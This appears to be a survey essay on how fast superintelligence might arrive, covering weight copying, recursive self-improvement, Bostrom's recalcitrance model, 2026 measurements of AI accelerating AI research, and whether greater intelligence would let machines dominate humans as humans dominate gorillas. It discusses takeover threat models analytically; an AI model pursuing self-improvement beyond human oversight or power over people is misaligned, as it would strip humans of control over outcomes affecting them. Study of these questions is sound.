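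## Copying, self-improvement and the speed of change

Chips and power stations take years to build, but the mind that uses them is software that its makers need to train only once. Because software is cheap to copy, Bostrom thought in 2003 that artificial minds could quickly become very numerous, unless giving all the hardware to a single large mind proved more efficient. Copying and self-improvement together are the second feature that might make superintelligence new, and copying is the easier of the two to compare with what living things already do.

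### Four ways of passing on information

An AI model stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training gradually adjusts. Copying the model means copying this list. Living things have three older ways of passing on information. Parents pass genes to their offspring. Bacteria also take up genes from their neighbours, including other species, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Humans, and to a lesser extent some other animals, pass on skills through imitation and teaching, and biologists call the result culture.

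| | Genes | Gene exchange between bacteria | Culture | Copied model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the information | Offspring | Neighbours, sometimes of another species | Anyone able to learn it | Any suitable computer |
| How much passes at once | A whole genome, or half of one from each parent | Usually a few genes | One skill or idea at a time | Everything in the weights |
| Accuracy | Very high: a human child has roughly 70 new mutations in six billion letters of DNA | Very high | Often poor | Exact, with routine error checks |
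| Does it carry what an individual learned? | Almost never | No | Yes, in part | Yes |
| Time needed | A generation | Minutes to hours | Minutes to years | Minutes to hours |

Most of the properties in the last column have precedents. Bacteria copy themselves almost perfectly, about every twenty minutes in good conditions, and can pass genes to cells that are not their offspring. People pass on what they learned in their own lifetimes through culture. Some bacteria also pass on acquired information to a limited extent. They cut fragments out of the viruses that attack them and store them in their own DNA, so their descendants inherit the immunity.

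But no organism passes on a whole learned mind. What an animal learns is stored mostly in the connections between its neurons, which it cannot transmit. A concert pianist's daughter still has to start with scales. A teacher can only help her build new connections of her own, over years and with many mistakes. A copied model doesn't have to relearn anything and can immediately do whatever the original could do. This is a difference in kind, because no earlier mind could be copied this way, even if such copying amounts to combining the accuracy of genes with the content of culture.

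*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on how fast AI might improve, cites work by Lewis and Laland which suggests that culture becomes much more useful as copying gets more reliable. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill lasts for about 10 links in a chain of learners. At 95% it lasts for about 20, and at 99.9% for about 1,000. A species that copies badly keeps losing what it discovers, so the degree of accuracy can determine whether knowledge accumulates at all. Computers can check files for errors as they copy them, which can make the chain as long as anyone likes.

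A bacterium copies its machinery along with its instructions, but a file of model weights does nothing until someone loads it onto chips that people have made. In this respect a model is more like a virus, which needs a cell to do anything. Copying the file takes almost no resources, but each running copy needs hardware and electricity.

The claim that today's models pass on everything they have learned is also only partly true. They learn mostly in training. What a running copy finds out during a task usually stays in the text it is working with, and its operators lose it unless they save that text or train on it later. During training, however, engineers can run copies of a model on different data at the same time and merge the resulting adjustments into one set of weights, so that each copy gains from the data all the others processed. No animal can combine learning in this way. Copies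 that differed slightly might also compete with one another, which raises a separate question about natural selection. A new channel of inheritance need not amount to a major evolutionary transition.

### Working on one's own design

People have long used schooling to improve their own minds and breeding to change other species, but both methods are slow. A geneticist who found a way to make children cleverer would not become cleverer herself, and would wait twenty years before those children could join her in the research. A machine that improved machines could use each improvement in the next round of work almost at once.

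Culture already contains loops of this sort, because people use computers to design better computers. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, proposed using computers to build a set of tools that would rapidly improve itself. The economist Robin Hanson asks why the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't apply equally to tools like Engelbart's. One answer is that people had to take part in every round of improvement. A machine that could improve itself without them would be new in kind, though that doesn't tell us how much faster the improvement would be.

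Bostrom expected a superintelligence to improve "its own source code", but that phrase fits present AI rather badly. The program that defines a large model is fairly short, and most of the model's ability lies in weights that nobody can read in detail. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* argues that training algorithms do most of the designing, while human insight contributes only at a high level. In practice, an AI that improves AI writes code, runs experiments and prepares data to help train a successor, and does not itself get better. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses "recursive self-improvement" for the full version, in which a system designs and develops its own successor with no human intervention.

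### Optimisation power and recalcitrance

Bostrom's 2014 book asks how long a machine would take to get from roughly human level to far beyond it. *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group guide to that chapter, gives his three scenarios. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom thinks that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely, though he doesn't exclude a slow one. He reasons from a simple relation:

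Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At a point Bostrom calls crossover, the system's own work becomes the main source of its improvement. From then on, optimisation power should grow with the system's intelligence.

In the simplest model, optimisation power is proportional to intelligence, so dI/dt = cI/R, where I is intelligence, R is recalcitrance and c is a constant. Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 a year. The growth of I then depends only on how R changes as I rises.

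| Recalcitrance | Formula for I after t years | Year 1 | Year 5 | Year 10 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as intelligence rises (R = 1/I) | 1/(1 − 0.1t) | 1.111 | 2.0 | Infinite | – |
| Constant (R = 1) | e^(0.1t) | 1.105 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 148 |
| Rises in proportion (R = I) | 1 + 0.1t | 1.100 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Rises with the square (R = I²) | √(1 + 0.2t) | 1.095 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |

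With constant recalcitrance, intelligence grows like money at compound interest. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, a machine that is twice as clever faces a problem that is twice as hard, so the two effects cancel and growth is linear. If recalcitrance rises with the square of intelligence, growth keeps slowing but never stops. If recalcitrance falls, each gain makes the next one easier, and intelligence reaches 10 in year nine, 100 about eleven months later, and infinity in year ten. No real machine could become infinitely intelligent, so the formula must fail before then, presumably when limits on energy, chips or physics raise recalcitrance again.

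All four machines improve themselves, starting from the same place with the same c, so a machine's ability to work on its own design doesn't mean that an intelligence explosion will follow. People who agree that AI will improve AI can still expect anything from a slow climb to a vertical one, and their disagreement about growth past crossover is about R. Early measurements wouldn't help them much, since the four results differ by less than 2% after a year.

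Bostrom considers how hard it would be to make progress on each path to greater intelligence, which he calls the path's recalcitrance. Better diet and public health give steeply diminishing returns. Organisations are also hard to improve, since an enormous effort makes the world only a couple of percent more productive each year. He thinks AI might be much easier to improve, because progress could be waiting on one last insight when everything else is ready, a machine could read the whole internet quickly, and its owners could buy it more hardware.

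In the discussion below the guide, a commenter asks why anyone would build a fast-reading machine of human-level intelligence that hadn't already read most of the internet. Later events have supported this objection. Companies trained models on vast amounts of online text and built gigawatt data centres long before they had anything that met Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, so much of the easy growth he imagined coming at the end has come earlier.

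The guide also questions the other half of the fraction, because the equation with cI assumes that the machine has already reached crossover. It uses Google to show how far away crossover can be. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, the company would save about 0.05% of its working time, so the next improvement would come 1.0005 times faster. More effort also doesn't always bring more progress. Funding for renewable energy research rose steeply after the oil crisis of 1979, but the guide finds surprisingly little relation between the funding and several measures of progress, some of which follow almost straight lines.

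The quantity I also has no unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale, meaning one on which an extra unit always stands for the same amount of improvement, as an extra degree Celsius does for temperature. Without such a scale, whether growth counts as "explosive" can depend on how I is measured. If researchers recorded the logarithm of I instead of I, the machine with constant recalcitrance would gain a steady 0.1 a year, and its exponential growth would become a straight line. The machine with falling recalcitrance would go to infinity in year ten on either scale.

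### Whether data keeps recalcitrance high

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, argues that recalcitrance will rise. He notes that if optimisation power and recalcitrance both increase linearly with intelligence, the rate of growth levels off at a constant and there is no explosion. He says Bostrom never mentions that recalcitrance might rise. That goes too far, because Bostrom expects diminishing returns sooner or later on most of the paths he considers. But Benthall is attacking an assumption Bostrom's argument needs, that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence.

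His target is prediction, which he takes to be part of intelligence in any field. He models a predicting machine with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is how probable the machine thinks a hypothesis is before it sees some data, and P(H|D) is how probable it thinks the hypothesis afterwards. The machine could predict better in four ways:

- It could calculate more accurately, but no calculation can be better than perfect.
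- It could calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start with better prior beliefs, but it has no intelligent way to choose those without using data.
- It could get better data, but for that it has to interact with the world.

Benthall concludes that a machine can't improve its predictions much by rewriting itself. It needs hardware and data from outside, and if these get harder to find, recalcitrance (the difficulty of making the machine more intelligent) rises. An AI testing whether a drug slows dementia would have to wait for the patients to age, however intelligent it was.

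Benthall has shown that there are limits to self-improvement, but not how high they are. A program that runs ten thousand times slower than the best possible one could improve a great deal before reaching the limit of its hardware. In some fields a machine can also produce its own data, by running a program to see whether it works or checking each step of a proof, without waiting for anything outside the computer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures clearly sped up at about the time of the first reasoning models in 2024, but warns that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up. Benthall's argument would lead one to expect roughly this pattern, with rapid gains where feedback is easy to get and slower ones where it has to come from the outside world. His case is therefore stronger for medicine than for programming,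 the field that matters most for self-improvement. Benthall grants that his argument isn't decisive.

### Growth modes

Some writers try to judge the speed of a takeoff from history, without estimating recalcitrance. Bostrom opens his book with such an argument, based on Hanson's estimates of how long the world economy took to double. It took 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, 909 years in farming societies and 6.3 years in industrial ones. Farming made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it about 140 times faster again. Another step of similar size would make the economy double about every two weeks.

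Bostrom says he doesn't place much weight on this pattern, and that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously doesn't need to rely on curve-fitting. His caution is justified, because three modes of growth give only two transitions to generalise from, and the hunter-gatherer figure depends on guesses about populations that left no records. Nobody has found a common cause of the two transitions that could be used to predict a third. In Hanson's model the present is still a mixture of farming and industry, so the world as a whole hasn't yet reached even the 6.3-year rate.

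Curves of this type have also failed before. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to the growth of the human population. It had nearly the same mathematical form as the curve for the machine whose recalcitrance falls, and it went to infinity on 13 November 2026. But population growth began to slow within about a decade of the forecast, and that day has passed with a little over eight billion people alive.

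Even if the pattern held, it would count against the idea that such a speed-up is unprecedented, because the speed-up would be the third great acceleration humans had caused in about twelve thousand years.

### The rise of humans over other apes

The other historical argument goes back about six million years, to when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated. Bostrom describes the changes in brain size and organisation that followed as relatively minor, and says that they led to a great leap in cognitive ability. If a modest change did that for an ape, a modest change might do it for a machine. (Whether the leap in intelligence is what put the fate of gorillas in human hands is a separate dispute.)

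"Fast" here means fast by the standards of evolution. Six million years is about 240,000 human generations. The analogy can suggest that abilities may grow out of proportion to the design changes that produce them, but it can't show whether a takeoff would last days or decades.

*Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes at length an influential reply by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees far better at all of these, but such changes didn't spread because they brought no immediate advantage. Selection doesn't favour a trait because it will help distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on knowledge, although the group may gain enormously. Once such abilities became advantageous,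 selection could favour the easy improvements in quick succession, and the result looked like a jump. AI developers, by contrast, aim at usefulness all the time, so they shouldn't leave many easy improvements unmade.

Christiano (*Takeoff speeds*, 2018) adds that it is easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. Somebody would therefore build a slightly worse superintelligence first, and it would already have transformed the world by the time the better one arrived. Christiano's "slow" takeoff is still much faster than most people outside the debate expect.

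*Continuing the takeoffs debate* finds the reply plausible but far from fully convincing. It assigns only 50% confidence to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at culture, and 30% to the claim that people will keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to AI. The field's history supports the second doubt. Researchers largely dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*, yet nearly all leading AI now uses them. Developers may also train for whatever is easiest to measure and hope that useful skills come with it, which is not so different from what evolution did.

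The essay also offers a rival explanation for the human leap. Culture may be of little use to a species until its members can copy one another accurately enough, and then suddenly become very useful. In that case the leap could have happened even under steady selection, and machines might have their own thresholds.

Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the inference from human evolution to a sudden jump in AI. Differences in how learning is passed on give some reason to agree with him. Before culture, nearly everything an ape learned was lost when it died. Once people could pass on more of what they learned, they began to accumulate knowledge that earlier animals had been losing for millions of years. AI developers already keep what a model learns in training, so they can't make that gain again. The closest equivalent to the apes' lost knowledge is the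 experience of a model's running copies, much of which is still lost when a task ends. The ape analogy would become more persuasive if someone found a good way to put all of that experience back into the weights.

### The pace of AI research in 2026

In 2026 outside evaluators and AI companies began to publish direct measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The longest time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

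The older doubling time was seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, noted the faster rate and predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) took up a sizeable share of computing. Growth had not slowed by November.

METR also spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause.

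Those figures give a rough estimate of how close AI is to crossover. If the rate of progress has gone from 1 to 2, and AI supplied 80% of the increase, then AI accounts for 0.8 of the current rate of 2, or 40%. That is less than the half Bostrom's definition requires, but far more than the 0.05% in the Google example. The true share may be higher, because the older rate already included some help from AI.

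METR lists several reasons to doubt its own numbers. Its index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

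Anthropic's staff gave much larger numbers, telling METR that the newest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated these quick polls as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, the company would speed up by less, because the slowest necessary part of a research project limits its pace. If a machine does half of a job instantly and people do the other half as before, the job gets done only twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that making research labour four times as fast would make AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast.

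OpenAI's figures show the same gap between activity and progress. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's research staff were using 3.1 working days of AI effort for every human working day. The company judged that it now had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and people still chose the research priorities. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and expects those tasks to become the bottlenecks. It says computing power may also limit progress.

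From January to July the agents' success rates generally rose, on harder tasks as well as easier ones. Researchers also delegated much more technical help and monitoring of training runs to them, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents produced. Some parts of the work are evidently much easier to automate than others, and a single value of R does not show this.

The slow steps are easier to see outside the AI companies. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, whose objection *Superintelligence 6* summarises, thinks that faster thought can't speed up progress much, because progress soon has to wait for slower processes. If AI let a laboratory think of ten times as many hypotheses while each experiment took as long as before, most of the hypotheses would be left waiting to be tested and checked. Benthall's point about data also applies, since the results have to come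 from the world.

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that benchmarks mislead people about the speed of AI progress as well as AI's ability. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in-house, where tasks are messier, and finds that AI handles much shorter tasks there. On OpenAI's real work, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would suggest. His comparison is a good reason not to read a 27-hour horizon as 27 hours of ordinary office work, but it doesn't rule out that progress has sped up. Anthropic's benchmark scores have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express, though Naam distrusts this kind of evidence.

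The evidence shows a steep, continuous trend that has become steeper. Progress on benchmarks sped up around 2024 and again after October 2025, but no system went from ordinary to superhuman in days. Some commentators thought the second change might be a single jump rather than a lasting change in the rate. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the public models alone could fit that view, with the jump at Claude Mythos, but that Anthropic's unreleased models fit a continuing acceleration better.

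A doubling of the rate is a real change, but a much smaller one than the changes of more than a hundredfold in Hanson's figures. Any ability that grows tenfold in a year is changing dramatically faster than genetic evolution, but human technology was already changing much faster than genetic evolution too.

Researchers can't yet tell from the 2026 figures whether a machine's recalcitrance is constant or falling. Progress would accelerate in either case, and they have only a year or two of data, measured on a scale that nobody fully trusts. Data from the next few years should be more informative. If the rate of progress settles at about twice its old level, AI will have given research a single large boost. If the rate doubles again, and then again after a shorter interval, recalcitrance is probably falling.

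## Whether greater intelligence brings dominance

No matter how quickly a machine became more intelligent, it would be a threat only if intelligence brought power. Bostrom and Price both think it does, and both argue from the human case. Bostrom compares humans under a superintelligence to gorillas, whose fate now depends on humans, a more intelligent species. The second of Price's three propositions is that intelligence accounts for human success.

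The comparison with gorillas is about dependence, and it doesn't require anyone to be cruel. Few people have ever wished gorillas harm, but gorillas declined because people cleared their forests, hunted them for meat and infected them with diseases. Dependence can even help a species. Mountain gorillas have become more numerous since the 1980s because people chose to protect them, though the gorillas had no say in either outcome.

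The argument could fail if something other than intelligence made humans dominant, or if intelligence did so in circumstances that would not recur for a machine.

### Mass, persistence and control

Whether humans dominate the Earth depends on the measure. In *The Biomass Distribution on Earth* (2018), Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated the mass of carbon in each major group of organisms and put the total at about 550 gigatonnes.

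| Group | Gigatonnes of carbon | Tonnes for each tonne of humans |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 450 | 7,500 |
| Bacteria | 70 | 1,200 |
| All animals | 2 | 33 |
| Livestock | 0.1 | 1.7 |
| Humans | 0.06 | 1 |
| Wild mammals | 0.007 | 0.1 |

Humans make up about one ten-thousandth of life on Earth by mass. Trees, which don't think, make up roughly 60%, according to *The Woody Planet*. But humans and their livestock together outweigh all wild mammals by more than twenty to one. Bar-On and his colleagues also estimated that the mass of large mammals, including people and livestock, has roughly quadrupled since before humans spread. That estimate is less certain, and *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* argues that journalists and campaigners have ignored Bar-On's own warning about how hard the earlier mass is to estimate.

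Other measures reverse the order. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* multiplies each group's mass by the distance it travels. The total is much less than 50 gigatonne-kilometres a year for bacteria and other simple cells, and about 4,000 for humans, not counting cars. Bacteria rank far higher by persistence, having existed for more than three billion years, compared with 300,000 years for *Homo sapiens*.

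Bostrom's argument requires control, in the sense that what happens to one species depends on what another chooses to do, but not mass or persistence. A species can have great mass without control. Cattle are among the most successful large animals that have ever lived, measured by total mass, but only because humans raise them for food. Humans might likewise stay numerous under a superintelligence without deciding anything important.

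A species also doesn't control another just because the other depends on it. Humans would soon die without bacteria, while most bacteria would be little affected if humans disappeared. But bacteria can't threaten to withdraw what they provide, and no one can bargain with them. Humans also have little control over bacteria as a whole. They have the most control over animals that are large, few and slow to breed, such as gorillas. Humans are large and slow to breed too, but they are numerous.

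### Sagan and Mayr

If intelligence reliably brought success, one might expect evolution to have produced it often. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr disagreed about this in 1995, in a newsletter about the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. *A Debate Between Ernst Mayr and Carl Sagan* (1996) reprints the exchange.

Mayr guessed that as many as 50 billion species have lived on Earth, and noted that only one acquired the intelligence needed for a civilisation. Eyes, by contrast, evolved independently scores of times. He thought high intelligence might be rare either because natural selection does not favour it, contrary to what people expect, or because it is extraordinarily difficult to acquire. Large brains use a great deal of energy, and on one account mothers' arms were free to carry helpless infants only after human ancestors left the trees.

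Sagan granted that evolution doesn't plan ahead. But other things being equal, he wrote, "it is better to be smart than to be stupid", and he saw an overall trend towards intelligence in the fossil record. Mayr answered that if this were true, bacteria, fungi and plants should have become smart, and they never did. Sagan replied that some bacteria did, because the first simple cells are our ancestors. He also objected that Mayr had counted species when he could have counted planets. Only one species in 50 billion has built radio telescopes, but that species arose on the only inhabited planet anybody has examined, with billions of years still to go. If one planet is too few to generalise from, Mayr's calculation fails as well, because it relies on the same planet.

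Sagan was right that Mayr couldn't hold both positions, but Sagan's own count of planets is no better. Anyone able to make such a count will find at least one success, their own planet, and this observation selection effect is a problem for arguments from human evolution generally. Neither man's figures bear directly on whether intelligence brings power, since a trait can be very rare because it is hard to evolve and still give a decisive advantage to whoever gets it. Intelligence could also be rare for another reason. Discussing the Aztecs, Sagan said that slightly more capable civilisations may eliminate competitors that would have developed the same abilities if left alone. If species do this too, a planet would have only one technological species at a time, however useful intelligence was.

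Slijepcevic attributes to Mayr the view that humanlike intelligence is an obstacle to long survival, because clever species build dangerous technologies. In the reprinted debate, Mayr says only that other organisms get along fine without high intelligence and that civilisations don't last long. Someone has since argued for the stronger view at length.

### Klotz's argument that intelligence endangers its owner

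Klotz argues in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (August 2026) that the long-term value of general intelligence is unproven and may be negative. By general intelligence he means flexible problem-solving across many kinds of situation, rather than a specialised skill such as a bat's echolocation. He judges success by how long a species lasts because the measures people tend to use, technology and control of the environment, are things intelligent species are good at.

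Klotz begins with lineages that have lasted without great intelligence. Horseshoe crabs have existed for more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*. Sharks have survived at least four of the five great mass extinctions, and certain sulphur bacteria have barely changed shape in 2.3 billion years. These comparisons set whole lineages against one species. The four living species of horseshoe crab are all far younger than 450 million years, and it would be fairer to compare their lineage with the primates or the mammals. Mayr estimated that an average species lasts about 100,000 years. By that low estimate, humans have already lasted three times as long as average. Klotz also admits that he is looking at survivors, and that many unintelligent lineages died out.

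His evidence on brain size is more interesting. One study found that birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates. Another found that large-brained mammals are at greater risk of extinction, because they have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and produce smaller litters. So a large brain may help an individual while making its species more vulnerable to extinction. But people are the reason most endangered mammals are in danger. The second study therefore partly measures how slow-breeding animals fare once a more powerful species has spread across the planet, which is Bostrom's point about the gorillas.

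Klotz then treats mass extinctions as natural experiments. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago wiped out about 76% of species. The survivors tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, and to live in burrows or water. Mammals survived with modest brains, which grew larger later as they moved into niches the dinosaurs had left. The extinction 252 million years ago, which killed about 81% of marine species, also spared small generalists. Klotz notes that cognitive ability isn't among the factors in the analyses he cites, but that may only mean that nobody tested it. A bigger problem is that no animal alive at either time had general intelligence in his sense, so these extinctions can't show whether it helps a species survive. He calls it speculative to suppose that a more intelligent species would have done better, but it is equally speculative to suppose that it wouldn't have.

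Klotz's most original argument in the paper is what he calls the existential risk paradox. He argues that general intelligence is the only biological strategy that threatens the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs, for example, have never created such a danger for themselves. Humans took about 290,000 years to invent agriculture and only another 10,000 to invent nuclear weapons. He thinks this was no accident, because any ability to change the world fundamentally can exceed the ability to predict the results.

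The word "only" is too strong, because theoretical biologists have described how competition between individuals can favour traits that drive their whole population extinct. This process, which they call evolutionary suicide, requires no intelligence. Klotz also infers a "rapid and predictable" pattern from one species, which has not gone extinct so far. Rivalry may explain as much of the danger as intelligence does, since states built nuclear arsenals largely out of fear of one another.

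Klotz concludes that researchers' usual worry about artificial general intelligence, how to give it the right goals, is too narrow. He thinks a system with good goals would still have the same liability, because every major capability it gained could also cause an unintended catastrophe. He wants developers to have to show that the risks are manageable, but he doesn't ask for a ban. He adds that if the systems could be conscious, their makers would owe them decent prospects, as parents owe their children.

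Klotz considers the best objection to be that intelligence can also prevent extinctions, for example by deflecting an asteroid, which no horseshoe crab could do. Sagan had gone further and argued that every long-lived civilisation must learn to deflect asteroids or be destroyed. Klotz answers that no species has yet shown that it can save itself, and that humans create dangers faster than they learn to control them. The first of these claims has been weaker since 2022, when NASA changed the orbit of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it.

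Even if Klotz is right, he hasn't refuted the gorilla comparison. A species must be extremely powerful to build weapons that could end its own existence, so his paradox assumes that intelligence brings power. He disputes only whether that power lasts. Even temporary power would endanger people, because a superintelligence could ruin them long before it ruined itself.

### Kelly's objection to the ladder

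Mayr, Sagan and Klotz all write as if species could be ranked by intelligence. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, says this is a mistake left over from the old picture of evolution as a ladder, with fish below reptiles and humans at the top. Every species alive today has gone through the same billions of years of unbroken reproduction, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. Kelly thinks there is no ladder of intelligence either. He invites readers to rank eight animals, including a parrot, an octopus and a blue whale, and says there is no scientific measure for doing so. Squirrels remember where they left thousands of acorns, which no human could do. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" has no meaning, and that artificial minds will be different from ours but not superior.

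Kelly is right about evolution, and biologists would agree with him. But his conclusion about machines doesn't follow, because Bostrom doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's reply to another critic, quotes a note in Bostrom's book saying that one could represent a mind's abilities in many dimensions instead. Bostrom's definition already fits this, since a mind that beats another in practically every field comes out ahead under almost any weighting of the fields. Kelly would say that no such mind is possible, because engineers always have to trade one ability against another. But he also expects people to combine many specialised kinds of thinking into complex "societies of mind", and such a system might escape most of the trade-offs.

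Control requires much less than superiority in every ability. A squirrel's memory, for example, does not protect it from a chainsaw. Still, Kelly's objection shows that anyone who predicts machine dominance should say which abilities would produce it.

Brain size alone probably does not explain human dominance. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Davis (2014) observes that brains grew far more over the long evolution leading up to humans than in the final step to humans, yet the earlier growth brought no comparable power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to humans as humans do to mice, but Davis asks what would follow if it were more like an elephant compared to a mouse. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* similarly notes that elephants do not rule gnats.

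MIRI replies that the gap between a superintelligence and humans would be far larger than the gap between elephants and mice. Scientists who thought a million times faster than people would get through about 115 years of thought in an hour and 2,700 in a day. That would be an enormous advantage wherever thinking was the slow part of the work. But Davis doubts that power keeps pace with intelligence, and a larger gap doesn't answer that doubt. Answering it requires knowing what the last step in intelligence added that the earlier ones lacked.

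### Culture as the source of human power

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans are good at learning from one another but not especially good at working things out alone. Useful techniques, he argues, accumulate over generations until nobody could have invented them all. In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, the philosopher Levy (2016) uses this account to argue against Bostrom, citing the misfortunes of some explorers.

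In 1846 two British ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in the Arctic. Their commander, Sir John Franklin, was on his fourth Arctic trip, and his men were well equipped, but all of them died in a place that the Netsilik Inuit considered rich in resources. The Netsilik knew how to scrape, moisten and stretch caribou skins for clothing that kept heat in and let sweat out. They could build snow houses that stayed above 10°C inside when it was −25°C outside, without melting the walls. Half a century later Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island and survived because the Netsilik taught him.

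Robert Burke and William Wills had similar trouble crossing Australia in 1861. They watched Aboriginal people make cakes from the nardoo plant and then made their own, but did not roast the seed cases before grinding them. The cakes filled their stomachs while depriving them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths.

AI Impacts makes the argument with two invented people. Alice is a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to fetch a pot of water. Bob is an average American of this century who can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's power comes from the intelligence of other people, most of whom are dead.

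Price's account of human intelligence supports this argument more than it supports his own. If human intelligence has stayed as constant as he says, it can't by itself explain why the human population has grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand to over eight billion in the past 70,000 years, but the growth of accumulated knowledge can.

But all these cases compare humans with other humans. Franklin's sailors had the same sort of brains as the Netsilik, so comparing them can show that culture matters a great deal, but not that brains don't matter. A gorilla brought up on King William Island would never have learned to build a snow house. This is in effect Bostrom's answer. In 2009 he already credited brains with humanity's complex social organisation and its accumulation of technical and scientific advances. In *Superintelligence 8 cognitive superpowers*, the reading-group guide to the relevant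 chapter of his book, a reader sums up the later version as saying that slightly better mental faculties allowed better cultural transmission, which made the species successful.

The same reader asks why the faculties in question should be general intelligence rather than narrower improvements in storing and passing on information. An experiment that Levy describes gives this some support. Researchers showed children and chimpanzees how to pull in sweets with a rake, holding it tines down, so that many of the sweets slipped through. The chimpanzees turned the rake over and used the flat side, while the children copied what they had seen. The chimpanzees reasoned better, but humans are the species that has rakes. Faithful copying can look foolish in a single case, but it helps over many generations because most learners can't tell which steps matter, such as roasting the nardoo.

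### Whether machines inherit the advantage

If human power depends on a shared stock of knowledge, a machine with a superb brain but no access to that stock would be in the same position as Alice. Present AI systems are in nearly the opposite position, because they start by absorbing much of what people have written down and can make exact copies of what they have learned. AI Impacts guesses that AI systems will easily beat humans at using shared knowledge and coordinating with one another. If so, they would be more formidable competitors on the cultural account of human power than on the account based on individual intelligence.

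Some inherited human knowledge is harder for a machine to acquire. People learn much of what they know by living among others and handling their tools, and a factory contains its builders' knowledge even if they never wrote it down. Levy adds that if practical skill can't be put fully into statements, reading everything will not supply it. A model trained on every published description of a caribou parka may still be unable to sew one, though it could hire someone who can or direct a robot that learns by practice.

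The number of people working on a problem also matters. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his century. AI Impacts concludes that a machine somewhat cleverer than one person shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society. This is a good objection to stories in which a single genius machine takes over in a week. It is much weaker against a hundred thousand copies working together, whose number would be limited by hardware rather than by a shortage of geniuses.

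What a person can do with society's knowledge also depends on money, rights, allies and trust. AI systems can't own property or hold office, and any money they earn goes to their owners. As long as these rules hold, humans can decide whether to give machines such rights, a choice gorillas never had about humans.

Levy hopes for something better than rules. He argues that groups reason well when their members disagree, so intelligent machines would have reason to keep human cultures flourishing as a source of different opinions. He concedes that the machines might simulate the disagreement instead. Even if they didn't, they could want human opinions without letting humans decide. His stronger suggestion is that humans could adopt what the machines discover, as rival groups have always borrowed from each other. Gorillas couldn't learn metallurgy from their human neighbours, but humans could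 use a machine's inventions, at least where they understood them or could trust them without understanding.

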